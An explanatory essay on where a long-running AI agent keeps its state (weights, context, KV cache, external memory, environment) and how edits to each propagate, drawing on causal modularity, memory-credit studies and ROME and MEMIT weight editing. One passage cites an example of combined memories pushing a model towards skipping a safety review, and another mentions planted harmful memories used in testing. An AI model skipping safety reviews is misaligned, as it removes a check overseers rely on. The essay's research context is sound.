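# Intervening on an AI agent's memory, context and weights

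## Where a long-running agent keeps its state

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as searching the web, running code or booking a courier, and then carries them out. It feeds each result back to the model before asking for the next action. A long-running agent does this for hours, or returns to the same user over months. What it does at any moment depends on the model's trained parameters, the text the model receives, vectors that the serving computer has kept from earlier computation, notes in a database, and what the agent has already done in the world. These make up the agent's state, which is everything that persists from one step to the next and can change what the agent does.

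Some of an agent's state is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Someone then has to edit it, which means deliberately changing one store from outside the agent's normal operation. This is difficult because the stores feed one another. A change to one may never reach the others, or may spread further than intended.

*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) lists a set of production coding agents that averaged 83 turns per session, with inputs of about 154,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A consumer chat service in the same list averaged about two turns and 2,300 tokens. State can also persist between sessions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues' survey of 435 works, *Always-On Agents* (2026), defines its subject by this persistence, so a coding assistant that keeps a repository's conventions from week to week qualifies even if it is switched off in between. Of the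 works the survey categorized, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 66 with forgetting it.

### One cycle of operation

Suppose an agent arranges deliveries for an online shop. In March a customer mentioned her home town, and the agent stored the sentence "the customer lives in Leeds". In June she orders a kettle.

1. The harness, which is the program that runs the loop around the model, searches the external memory for anything relevant to the order. It finds the Leeds record.
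2. The harness builds the context, the text that the model will receive for this step: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far, the retrieved record and the new order.
3. The model processes the whole of this text before it produces a word. This pass is called prefill.
4. During prefill the serving system saves a key and a value (two vectors, explained below) for each token in every layer of the model. This is the KV cache.
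5. The model generates its output one token at a time. Here the output is a request to call the courier's booking tool with an address in Leeds.
6. The harness makes the call, and the environment changes: the courier's system now contains a booking. The harness appends the confirmation to the context.
7. The agent writes a new record to its memory, say "kettle sent to Leeds, 12 June".

The middle of this cycle usually repeats many times before the user gets a response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. Codex sends the entire conversation with each query so that the server does not have to store it, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy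 of the previous one.

An agent's context soon fills up with its own work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows one production session over 261 steps. At the first step, system messages (instructions, tool descriptions and stored memories) made up 99.7% of the context. By the last step, 84.3% of the context was history, mostly tool calls and their results, and the model had to process 166,721 tokens to produce a 151-token action.

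An agent's context does not grow steadily, because harnesses also cut it down. In compaction, a model summarises the conversation and the summary replaces it. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied Microsoft's Deep Research agent, whose median context grew from 9,764 tokens on the first call to 68,118 on the thirtieth. Yet the context shrank at least once in 90.9% of sessions with more than one call, and the median cut left less than a quarter of the context. The data do not record the causes, which could have been compaction, truncation or a switch to another model.

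Agents differ most in how they write to memory. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten systems. The simplest split the history into pieces and index them without a language model. Mem0 uses a language model to rewrite the conversation as short facts and to decide, for each fact, whether to add it, update an existing one or delete one. Letta gives the agent's model tools for reading and writing memory and lets it decide when to use them. Writing a session to memory took from about a millisecond to around ten seconds, and occasionally more than a hundred seconds. An agent that starts its next session before the write has finished works from the old memory. None of the ten systems forgets anything by default.

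### Attention, prefill and the KV cache

Most of these stores are familiar from ordinary software. The KV cache is not, and it needs some explanation.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer it multiplies the token's current representation by three trained matrices and obtains three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a drawer, and a value like the drawer's contents. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the operation that combines them:

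$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one to a row, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ scores every query against every key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add to one. Multiplying these weights by $V$ gives each query's weighted average of the values. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. When the delivery agent's model reaches the address field of the booking, a good match between the current query and the key at "Leeds" gives the value at "Leeds" a large weight in the average.

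Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These do not change as the text grows, so serving systems cache them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides inference into a prefill phase, which processes the whole input at once and fills the cache, and a decoding phase, which uses the cache to generate the output one token at a time.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. *vToken* (2026) gives its size per token as $2 \times L \times H \times D$ numbers for a model with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads (parallel copies of the operation above) and vectors of length $D$ per head. The 2 accounts for the key and the value. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 16-bit numbers needs about 0.8 MB per token, or more than 25 GB for a context of 32,000 tokens. Newer designs shrink the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. Arya and colleagues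 used one such layout, that of Llama-2-70B, as a public stand-in for Microsoft's confidential models. It needs only 327,680 bytes per token, but the largest 1% of Deep Research sessions would still overflow an 80 GB graphics processor.

Why does a cached entry depend on all the text before it? Write $h_j^{(\ell)}$ for the representation of token $j$ after layer $\ell$. The key of that token in layer $\ell$ is

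$$k_j^{(\ell)} = W_K^{(\ell)}\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

and the value has the same form with another matrix. In the first layer, $h_j^{(0)}$ comes from token $j$ and its position alone. But attention in the first layer mixes the values of tokens $1$ to $j$ into $h_j^{(1)}$, and the second layer computes its keys and values from that mixture. From the second layer upwards, each entry is thus a function of every token up to and including its own.

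Suppose "Leeds" is token 500 in a context of 10,000 tokens and is replaced with "Lyon". Cache entries 1 to 499 remain correct. The other 9,501 are out of date because they were computed from the old text, even though nearly all of their tokens are unchanged. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, confirmed that the earlier entries are unaffected. When a field in the prompt changed, the cached vectors before it deviated by exactly 0.0. Because a change makes the later entries out of date, servers reuse a cache only up to the first token where the new prompt differs from the old one. Agents that append to their context benefit from this rule. In Deep Research, about 80% of the context tokens came from cache.

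### The stores compared

| Store | What it holds | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Shared between users? | Can a person read it? | How to edit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained parameters, sometimes with a small adapter trained on top | The developer, by training; in some research systems, the agent as it runs | Until the next training run or model change | Normally yes; an adapter may serve one customer | No | Further training, or methods that alter chosen parameters |
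| Context | Instructions, history, tool results, retrieved memories | The harness, from what users, tools and the model produce | One call; the harness then extends or rebuilds it | No, apart from common instructions | Mostly | Add, remove or replace text before the next call |
| KV cache | Keys and values for each token in each layer | The serving system, during prefill and generation | Often minutes | Only where contexts begin identically | No | Discard and recompute, or alter the vectors directly |
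| External memory | Records, summaries, logs, search indexes | The agent, the harness or a separate extraction model | Until someone deletes it | Usually per user, sometimes per team | Text yes, index vectors no | Add, update or delete records |
| Environment | Files, databases, bookings, sent messages | The agent's actions, and anyone else with access | Indefinitely | Often | Usually | Act again through tools; some effects allow only a compensating action, such as a refund |

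The context is text, but its operator cannot always read all of it. Bolin explains that when Codex compacts a conversation, OpenAI's server returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that represents the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. An operator who searches the context for "Leeds" will find no match in that item, even if it contains information about Leeds.

How long the cache lasts depends on hardware and price. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced the now standard practice of storing it in small blocks on the graphics processor, where space is scarce. The deployment that Chang and colleagues studied discards an entry after five minutes without use, and 59.4% of its coding sessions lost their cache at least once because the user took longer than that to reply. The cache is also tied to a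 machine. Arya and colleagues found that 88.9% of the context came from cache when consecutive calls went to the same deployment of the model, compared with 29.0% when the next call went to another deployment in the same region.

None of this loses information. Chang and colleagues call the KV cache "performance state" because the server can always rebuild it by running prefill again, which takes time and money. Files, databases and effects on outside services are "persistent correctness state", which the agent needs to keep working correctly. Designers now take this difference into account. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps an append-only log of everything that happened in a session, outside both the harness and the container where code runs. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The log is also separate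 from the context window, so messages can still be fetched after compaction removes them from the context.

The environment increasingly stores an agent's state too. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with a permanent workspace of files, terminals, browsers, calendars and databases, along with reusable procedures for common tasks. Ding and colleagues treat payments, messages and other outside effects as consequences linked to the agent's state, not as part of it. For editing, a broader definition that includes these effects is safer, because a booking in a courier's system persists and can change what the agent does next, whoever owns the system.

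### The cycle as an update rule

Let the state at step $t$ be $x_t = (\theta_t, c_t, k_t, M_t, s_t)$: weights, context, KV cache, external memory and environment. One cycle is then

$$x_{t+1} = U(x_t, u_t, a_t, f_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the new input from the user, $a_t$ the action and $f_t$ the feedback from tools. The next state depends on the current one and on what has just come in, gone out and come back.

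Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, supply the parts of $U$ that concern memory and the environment. The environment moves to its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on its present state and the action:

$$s_{t+1} \sim \Psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Retrieval selects a signal $m_t = R(M_t, o_t, \mathcal{Q})$ from the memory $M_t$, given the agent's observation $o_t$ and its task $\mathcal{Q}$. To update the memory, a formation operator $F$ extracts candidate memories from the material $\phi_t$ that the step produced, and an evolution operator $E$ merges them with the existing memory, so that $M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t))$.

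In the usual case, the weights stay fixed, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$, and the harness assembles the context from the earlier context, the input, the feedback and $m_t$. The cache depends only on the weights and context, $k_t = P(\theta_t, c_t)$, as long as the server computed it from the current versions of both.

An edit sets one component of $x_t$ to a new value, after which $U$ applies as before. (Whether one component can change while the others follow their usual rules must be tested separately.) Under this rule, an edit can fail to change what the agent does. Hu and colleagues point out that some agents retrieve from memory only once, at the start of a task. If an operator corrects $M$ at step 5 of such a task, the correction cannot affect the agent's actions until the next task begins. The context still contains the old record, and any new memory the agent forms from that context may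 put the old fact back into the store.

### From Leeds to Lyon

In September the customer moves to Lyon, and an operator changes the record. By then the old address may have spread to several places.

External memory holds more than the record. A summary written in July might describe "a repeat customer in the north of England who prefers morning delivery". It is derived from the Leeds record and is now wrong, but a search for "Leeds" will not find it. The session logs also contain the original conversation. If the memory system only appends, it adds the Lyon sentence to the index without removing the Leeds one, and the next retrieval may return either.

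If a session is open, the current context holds the retrieved record, the courier's confirmation and perhaps a delivery plan that the model drew up from both. An operator could rewrite these passages. Codex, by contrast, appends a message with the new value when the working directory changes mid-conversation, and leaves the earlier message unchanged to keep the cache valid. A correction made this way leaves both Leeds and Lyon in the context.

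The cached activations are computed from the text. While "Leeds" remains in the context, the keys and values at its position and at every later token reflect it. Letting the cache expire doesn't help, because the next prefill will compute the same vectors again.

An agent's state also includes outside commitments, such as a parcel delivery it booked last week. The parcel is on its way to Leeds regardless of what the database contains. Ding and colleagues note that such commitments often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own the system that holds them. The agent can ask the courier to redirect the parcel, or pay for a second one.

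Finally, the shop may have fine-tuned an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on its past conversations with customers, which may have left a link between this customer and Leeds. The shop can't remove such a link by deleting a row, because it would be stored in the weights. Li warns that editing weights shared by all customers also affects other requests the model is serving at the same moment.

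Some mentions of "Leeds" are correct. The kettle went to Leeds in June, and the invoice and delivery history should continue to show that. An operator who replaced the word everywhere would correct the customer's address but falsify her order history.

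## What it means for two stores to be separately editable

Changing the customer's record from Leeds to Lyon appears to edit a single store. Whether the change also involves the other stores is a causal question, and philosophers have debated the general version since the 1990s under the name of modularity. A system is modular if someone could change one part while the other parts kept following the same rules.

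### Setting a variable

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave an influential definition of an intervention. In his models, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, each variable has its own equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To intervene on a variable $X$ is to replace its equation with $X = x$ and leave every other equation unchanged. Other variables may still change, but only if they are effects of $X$.

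Setting a variable is different from observing it. A falling barometer needle predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down won't cause a storm. Similarly, an agent's logs may show that orders go wrong whenever it retrieves a certain record. Deleting the record will help if it causes the errors, but not if difficult orders both trigger the retrieval and go wrong for other reasons.

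Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, makes modularity part of the definition of a mechanism. One of Woodward's examples is a block sliding down a ramp. Greasing the ramp changes the rule for friction but not the rule for gravity. Moving the ramp to a weaker gravitational field also reduces the friction, because the block presses less hard on the ramp, but friction still depends on that pressure in the same way. So a modular change can alter values throughout a system, as long as it leaves the other rules alone. When the operator corrects the Leeds record, the next context will contain different text, but the edit is still modular if the harness searches the memory and assembles the context exactly as before.

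Woodward draws a practical test from this. If changing the rule for one component always changes the rule for another, the division into components is probably wrong. Woodward thought psychologists' box diagrams rarely came with convincing evidence that the rules for their components could be changed separately. A diagram of an agent with separate boxes for weights, context and memory needs the same evidence.

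Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, connected these ideas to statistics. The causal Markov condition holds that once a variable's direct causes are known, nothing except its own effects helps to predict it further. For example, if an agent's memory acts only through the context, someone who knew the weights and the full context could not predict the next action any better by reading the memory database. Hausman and Woodward argued that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects must accept this condition. After the philosopher Nancy Cartwright exposed gaps in the argument, Hausman and Woodward (2004) rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) found the argument still invalid, but repairable with a different formulation of modularity.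 That dispute is about what follows from modularity, whereas Cartwright also made the more basic objection that many systems aren't modular.

### A rack bolted to a lever

*Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) describes a toaster in which a lever pushes up the rack and also breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing inside a working toaster can move the rack alone, but the lever still causes the rack to move. Cartwright also imagines a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one causal link without disturbing all the others. If causation required modularity, meaning that each link could be changed separately, then either nobody could build such a device or the events inside it would not be causes and effects. Cartwright finds both conclusions odd.

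Cartwright is attacking the version of modularity on which every effect in a system has its own cause, which could be used to vary it separately. Hausman defends this version by arguing that a complete cause includes background conditions, and that two effects of the same lever will not share all of these. For example, the toaster's rack depends on the bolt, but its circuit does not. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the machine this toaster, and so is not one of the causes at work inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more general reply, that a causal claim needs a definite answer to what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry one out. Newtonian mechanics can be used to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon alone were somewhere else, even if no physical process could move the moon without affecting the tides in other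 ways.

That reply may rescue the theory of causation, but it doesn't much help an operator, who needs edits that somebody can make. Cartwright's examples fit the operator's situation rather well. On a typical hosted service, the KV cache is bolted to the context, because the server computes it from the text and customers can't set it. A team that runs the model on its own machines can overwrite the vectors directly, so for them the two aren't bolted together. The encrypted item in a compacted Codex conversation resembles the sealed device, because the operator could discard it whole but can't change one address inside it.

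Another example in Cartwright's paper matters for measuring edits. Giving a patient a medicine puts the drug in the body, but it also makes the patient hopeful, and hope can aid recovery. Medical researchers give the control group a dummy treatment rather than look for a way to deliver the drug without the hope. Both groups then have hope, so its effect cancels out when they are compared.

### Weak coupling and slow coupling

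*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a middle case between complete independence and the bolted rack, called near-decomposability. Its example is a well-insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach a common temperature within hours, while the rooms take days. Simon drew two general claims, quoted in *Complex systems* (2011): each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one. For example, a room's temperature eventually depends on the average temperature of the room next door, but not on which cubicle there was warm.

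Some pairs of stores can be edited separately in the short run. During a single session the weights normally stay fixed, and some agents read their memory only at the start. Over months, memories shape contexts and contexts produce new memories, and if a shop fine-tunes an adapter on its conversations, both affect the weights. A test that stops after one turn therefore covers only the period when the stores look most independent.

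The long-run claim fits agents less well. One sentence among thousands in memory can decide where a parcel goes, and that can't be predicted from any average over the database. Memory and context are coupled only during retrieval and writing, which are rare, but the coupling can be strong. The context and its cache do not form a nearly decomposable system on any timescale, because the server recomputes the cache from the context as the text changes.

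### Three claims in one phrase

Because memory shapes the context and the context shapes memory, it is hard to say which is the cause of which. Writing the cycle out step by step removes the circle. Let $M_5$ be the memory at step 5, $c_6$ the context at step 6 and $a_6$ the action taken there, and treat each as a separate variable. The Lyon correction sets $M_5$, and its effects run forward only:

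$$M_5 \rightarrow c_6 \rightarrow a_6 \rightarrow M_7 \rightarrow c_8$$

In this unrolled picture, someone who calls two stores separately editable could mean any of the following:

1. An operator can set one store at a given step and leave the other as it is at that moment.
2. After the edit, the other stores still update, and the agent still reads them, by the same rules.
3. Two edits made together change the agent's behaviour by the sum of what each does alone.

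An operator who can write to both stores may still break the rule that computes one from the other. Suppose someone changes "Leeds" to "Lyon" in the text of the context while the server keeps using the cache computed from the original text. Each store is valid on its own, but the agent acts on a combination of states that its normal operation would never have produced.

Weights are also hard to edit separately because changing them can change how an agent writes its memory. Tallam (2026) observes in *Layered Mutability* that editing an agent's description of itself changes an instruction, while editing its weights changes the model that interprets the instruction. In a system such as Letta, that same model decides what to write to memory. If an operator retrains it to be terser and half the usual notes are missing a month later, the edit has changed both the weights and the memory. This is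 true even if we define the update rule as fixed and treat the weights as one of its inputs. Using a separate model to extract memories avoids this problem.

### When the effects of two edits do not add up

Edits can satisfy the first two claims and still fail the third. Suppose the delivery agent has a standing instruction to use the address from the customer's last order. The operator can change the memory record to Lyon, change the instruction to "use the address in the customer's record", or do both. The table shows invented counts of parcels sent to Lyon out of 100 test orders in each case.

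| | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds record | 2 | 2 |
| Lyon record | 10 | 94 |

The record alone adds 8 parcels and the instruction alone adds none, yet together they add 92. The interaction effect is the part that the two separate effects leave unexplained:

$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{first only}} - Y_{\text{second only}} + Y_{\text{neither}} = 94 - 10 - 2 + 2 = 84$$

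The last term adds the baseline back because both single-edit results include it, so subtracting them removes it one time too many. Neither edit touched the other store or changed a rule. The effects don't add up because the model reads the record and the instruction together, and each matters only when the other is present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the effect of one cause in a non-linear system depends on the values of the others, so any figure for that effect holds only for stated values of the other causes.

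Whether two edits interact also depends on the scale of measurement, so a claim that they don't means little unless the scale is given. If success rises from 10% to 20% with either edit alone and to 40% with both, the interaction is 10 percentage points. But each edit doubled the rate, with or without the other, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero.

Danig (2026), in *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems*, applies the same formula to two memories and proves a limit on it. Let $F(\delta)$ be the agent's expected behaviour, expressed as a list of measurements, when an intervention of size and direction $\delta$ acts on it. Then

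$$\left\| F(\delta_1+\delta_2) - F(\delta_1) - F(\delta_2) + F(0) \right\| \le H\,\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|$$

where $H$ bounds the second derivative of $F$, that is, how sharply the behaviour curves. Halving both interventions divides the bound by four, so small edits to a smoothly responding agent nearly add up. Text gives little reason to expect smoothness, however. Danig's own example is a pair of harmless memories, one of a deadline and one of a budget cut, that might together push a model towards skipping a safety review.

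### What remains after the edit is reversed

Reversing an edit to one store does not reverse what other stores absorbed while it was in force. Physicists call a similar lag in magnets hysteresis: iron stays partly magnetised after the field that magnetised it has gone. Tallam's framework gives the idea a formula for agents. It divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, later training for alignment, the agent's written description of itself, memory, and any changes to the weights while it runs. The drift $D(x, y)$ between an earlier state $x$ of the agent and a later state $y$ is a weighted sum. Each layer contributes the distance it has moved, on a scale suited to that layer, multiplied by its importance for safety. An operation $R_k$ restores the layers down to layer $k$ and leaves the deeper ones as they are. The hysteresis ratio is the drift that remains, as a share of the original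 drift:

$$H_k = \frac{D(x, R_k(y))}{D(x, y)+\varepsilon}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A ratio of 0 means the reversal worked completely, and a ratio of 1 means it had no effect.

In a small experiment, Tallam replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let it build up memories, and then restored the cautious text while keeping the memories. A second model scored how decisive the responses were. The average score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the reversal, so about two-thirds of the change remained ($(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0) = 0.68$).

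This calculation rightly scores behaviour instead of measuring the distance between states, because the formal definition counts an unrestored memory as remaining drift even if the agent never reads it again. It is harder to tell what caused the 5.4. The simulated users had kept asking for speed and confidence, and the memories recorded that. An agent that kept its cautious description throughout might also have become more decisive after meeting the same users, but the experiment didn't test this.

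Tallam's scores also form a two-by-two table. With the edited description, the agent scored 7.0 with or without the memories, so the interaction is $7.0 - 7.0 - 5.4 + 2.0 = -3.4$. The memories alone raised the score from 2.0 to 5.4, but they added nothing to the effect of the edited description. An operator who tested them only alongside that description would have concluded that they were harmless.

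The framework also ranks layers by how hard they are to govern. A layer's load is $\mu c(1-r)/(o+\varepsilon)$, where $\mu$ is how often it changes, $c$ how strongly it affects later behaviour, $r$ how reversible it is and $o$ how easily people can observe it. With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and runtime changes to the weights 0.90. Tallam chose these values by judgement, and the formula mostly makes that judgement explicit.

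### Including and withholding one memory

The obvious way to find out what a memory does is to run the agent with it and without it. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adds a run with an altered copy of the memory and computes two differences between scores:

$$\text{Utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{Stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

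The method keeps a memory if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. "Stability" is an odd name, because the score is highest when altering the memory ruins the answer. The stability condition rejects only memories whose altered copy does better than the original.

On 87 questions about long conversations, the method scored an average of 0.846 and rejected 99% of the harmful memories that Srivastava had planted. But its scoring compared each answer with the correct one, and it used the benchmark's own labels to screen out harmful memories, information that a working agent would lack.

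Srivastava tests each memory by itself, so the method cannot see how memories combine. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, measure a memory's contribution relative to a set $S$ of other memories that the agent already has in its context:

$$\Delta_i(S) = V(S \cup \{m_i\}) - V(S)$$

Here $V$ is how well the agent does at its task. The choice of $S$ matters a lot when two memories contain the same fact. Suppose two records both give the Lyon address, and 95 parcels in 100 arrive correctly if the agent sees either record or both, but none do if it sees neither. Removing either record alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Each therefore has a measured effect of $95 - 95 = 0$, although together they account for all 95 deliveries. The interaction is $95 - 95 - 95 + 0 = -95$. An operator who deletes one record and sees no change in behaviour therefore learns very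 little about whether the agent still uses the information.

Guo and colleagues address this by varying $S$. They test each memory alongside a random selection of the others, ranging from none to as many as fit in the space available. Some of these sets leave out the duplicate, which reveals the memory's contribution. They ran 1,041 such comparisons in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 86.9% produced no measurable change. Average credit was 0.176 just after the agent had failed at something and 0.029 otherwise. A memory's value was almost uncorrelated with how closely its text matched the current situation (the correlation was −0.011).

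A predictor trained on these comparisons then chose memories for new tasks. With a limit of 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.57% of the tasks, compared with 65.67% when keyword search chose the memories. But the predictor starts with no memories and adds them one at a time. If two records help only in combination, neither appears useful on its own, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss such pairs.

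### A changed outcome without a used fact

Editing a memory that matters can have no effect, but an edit can also have a large effect when the agent ignores the memory's content. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action systems, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The systems they studied also retrieved stored vectors from earlier experience. They changed the stored material in several ways and repeated each trial with the same random seed. One replacement contained a different fact, and another, which served as a placebo, contained the same fact in a different record. A third change altered a stored number by the smallest amount the number format allows.

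On a task that required a robot to remember a colour, exact repeats changed none of 388 outcomes, but the smallest possible numerical change switched 11.9% of them between success and failure. A changed outcome is therefore not enough to show that the robot used the altered information. Luo and colleagues measure the use of a fact as $\theta = \rho_T - \rho_S$, where $\rho_T$ is the share of outcomes that change when the fact changes and $\rho_S$ is the share that change when a replacement preserves the fact. In these trials $\theta$ was not clearly different from zero.

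That null result warrants caution because the robot was performing close to chance and some of the replacements never reached the part of the system that reads memory. The 11.9% also includes any effect of the procedure for installing the change. But the method can detect when a system uses a fact. When Luo and colleagues applied it to a simple scripted reader of text records, only the replacements with a different fact changed the reader's decisions.

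They also show how success rates can conceal sensitivity. If a memory turns ten failures in a hundred trials into successes and ten successes into failures, the success rate stays the same even though a fifth of the outcomes have changed. For the delivery agent, a fair test of the Lyon edit would include a reworded record that still gives Leeds as the address, because only the difference between the results of the two edits can be attributed to the new address.

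### Predicting a memory's effect in advance

These tests take many runs, and an agent in the middle of a task can't repeat each step a hundred times. Danig's proposal, Jacobian-causal memory control, is to estimate each memory's effect beforehand and check the estimate in use. The system stores an "influence signature" for every memory, a vector that predicts how including the memory will shift chosen measurements of the output:

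$$\phi_m = J_h(0)\,\delta_m$$

For an agent in state $h$, the Jacobian $J_h(0)$ is a table of how fast each measurement changes as the intervention grows from zero. Researchers who can't access the model's internals can estimate it from small trial runs.

At each step, the operator or a policy specifies the effect it wants, such as more caution in a recommendation. The controller looks for a permitted memory whose signature points that way, with penalties for side effects, policy risk and uncertainty. It then compares runs with and without the memory, using the same random draws, and calculates how far the observed shift $\widehat{\Delta}_m$ was from the prediction:

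$$D(m) = \frac{\|\widehat{\Delta}_m - \phi_m\|^2}{\|\phi_m\|^2 + \epsilon_0}$$

If a memory should have changed a single measurement by 0.4 but changed it by only 0.1, the squared error divided by the squared expected change is $0.09/0.16$, or about 0.56. If this ratio exceeds a set threshold, the controller withdraws the memory, restores an earlier checkpoint or holds the memory for review.

Danig proves that the error of a signature is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, where $L$ limits how quickly the Jacobian changes. This bound is useful only for small interventions, and recalling a single policy that flips a decision from "approve" to "decline" is not a small intervention. A signature is also specific to one version of the model in one state, so any edit to the weights would put every stored signature in doubt. A system that used signatures to control the memory would therefore tie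 the memory more closely to the weights.

Danig has not tested the controller, and the paper reports no measurements. Danig proposes comparing it with ordinary retrieval on equal budgets, and concedes that the paper's central claim would fail or shrink if simpler methods did as well.

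## Editing the weights, and when context overrides them

An operator who wants the Lyon correction to hold in every session, whatever the agent retrieves, might try to write it into the model's weights. Since 2022, researchers have had methods that can do this for a chosen fact in seconds. The edited model usually repeats the new fact, but its other answers often don't reflect what follows from it. The edit also applies to every request that uses the same weights.

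### Writing one fact into a matrix

Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network between attention operations. It multiplies each token's representation by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence that these networks help to recall facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which usually made the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the normal run.

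Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward networks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated the second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. Its input is a key that identifies the subject, and its output is a value that carries what the model associates with that subject. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in the KV cache.) Their editing method, ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes one association in three steps:

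1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, and average the input to $W$ at the last token of the name. This gives $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Search by gradient descent for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with the new fact. A penalty keeps its completions of "[subject] is a" close to what they were. The weights don't change during this search.
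3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys are distributed. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means.

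The same formula gives the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output of the matrix moves by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

A key receives none of the change only if the numerator is zero, and a key close to $k_*$ receives nearly all of it. Changing one customer's city to Lyon could therefore also shift the model's answer towards Lyon for a customer with a similar name. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier work proposing that facts with similar internal representations are the most exposed to unwanted changes. ROME also stores the fact under a key for its subject, which here is the customer. Asking who lives in Lyon produces a different key, so there is little reason to expect the edit to make the model answer with the customer's name.

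A successful edit shows that this matrix can carry a fact, but not that the model stored the fact there before the edit, or only there. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports experiments in which removing most feed-forward neurons left a model's predictions largely unchanged. Augenstein suggests that attention weights may hold more of the knowledge than the lookup-table picture implies.

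### Thousands of facts, and removable adapters

ROME solves for one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. It no longer requires the matrix to reproduce each new value exactly, and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new associations together:

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1$$

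Here $K_1$ and $M_1$ hold the new keys and values, one per column, and $R$ is the difference between the new values and what the old matrix $W_0$ produces from the new keys. $C_0$ represents the existing associations, and a larger $C_0$ makes the change smaller. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

After a batch of 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits made one after another, its accuracy was only 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

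But corrections to a running agent tend to arrive one by one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make edits to GPT-J one at a time, drawing on 2,000 facts. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously as edits accumulated. The model also lost some earlier edits, though only just over a third as many as with ROME.

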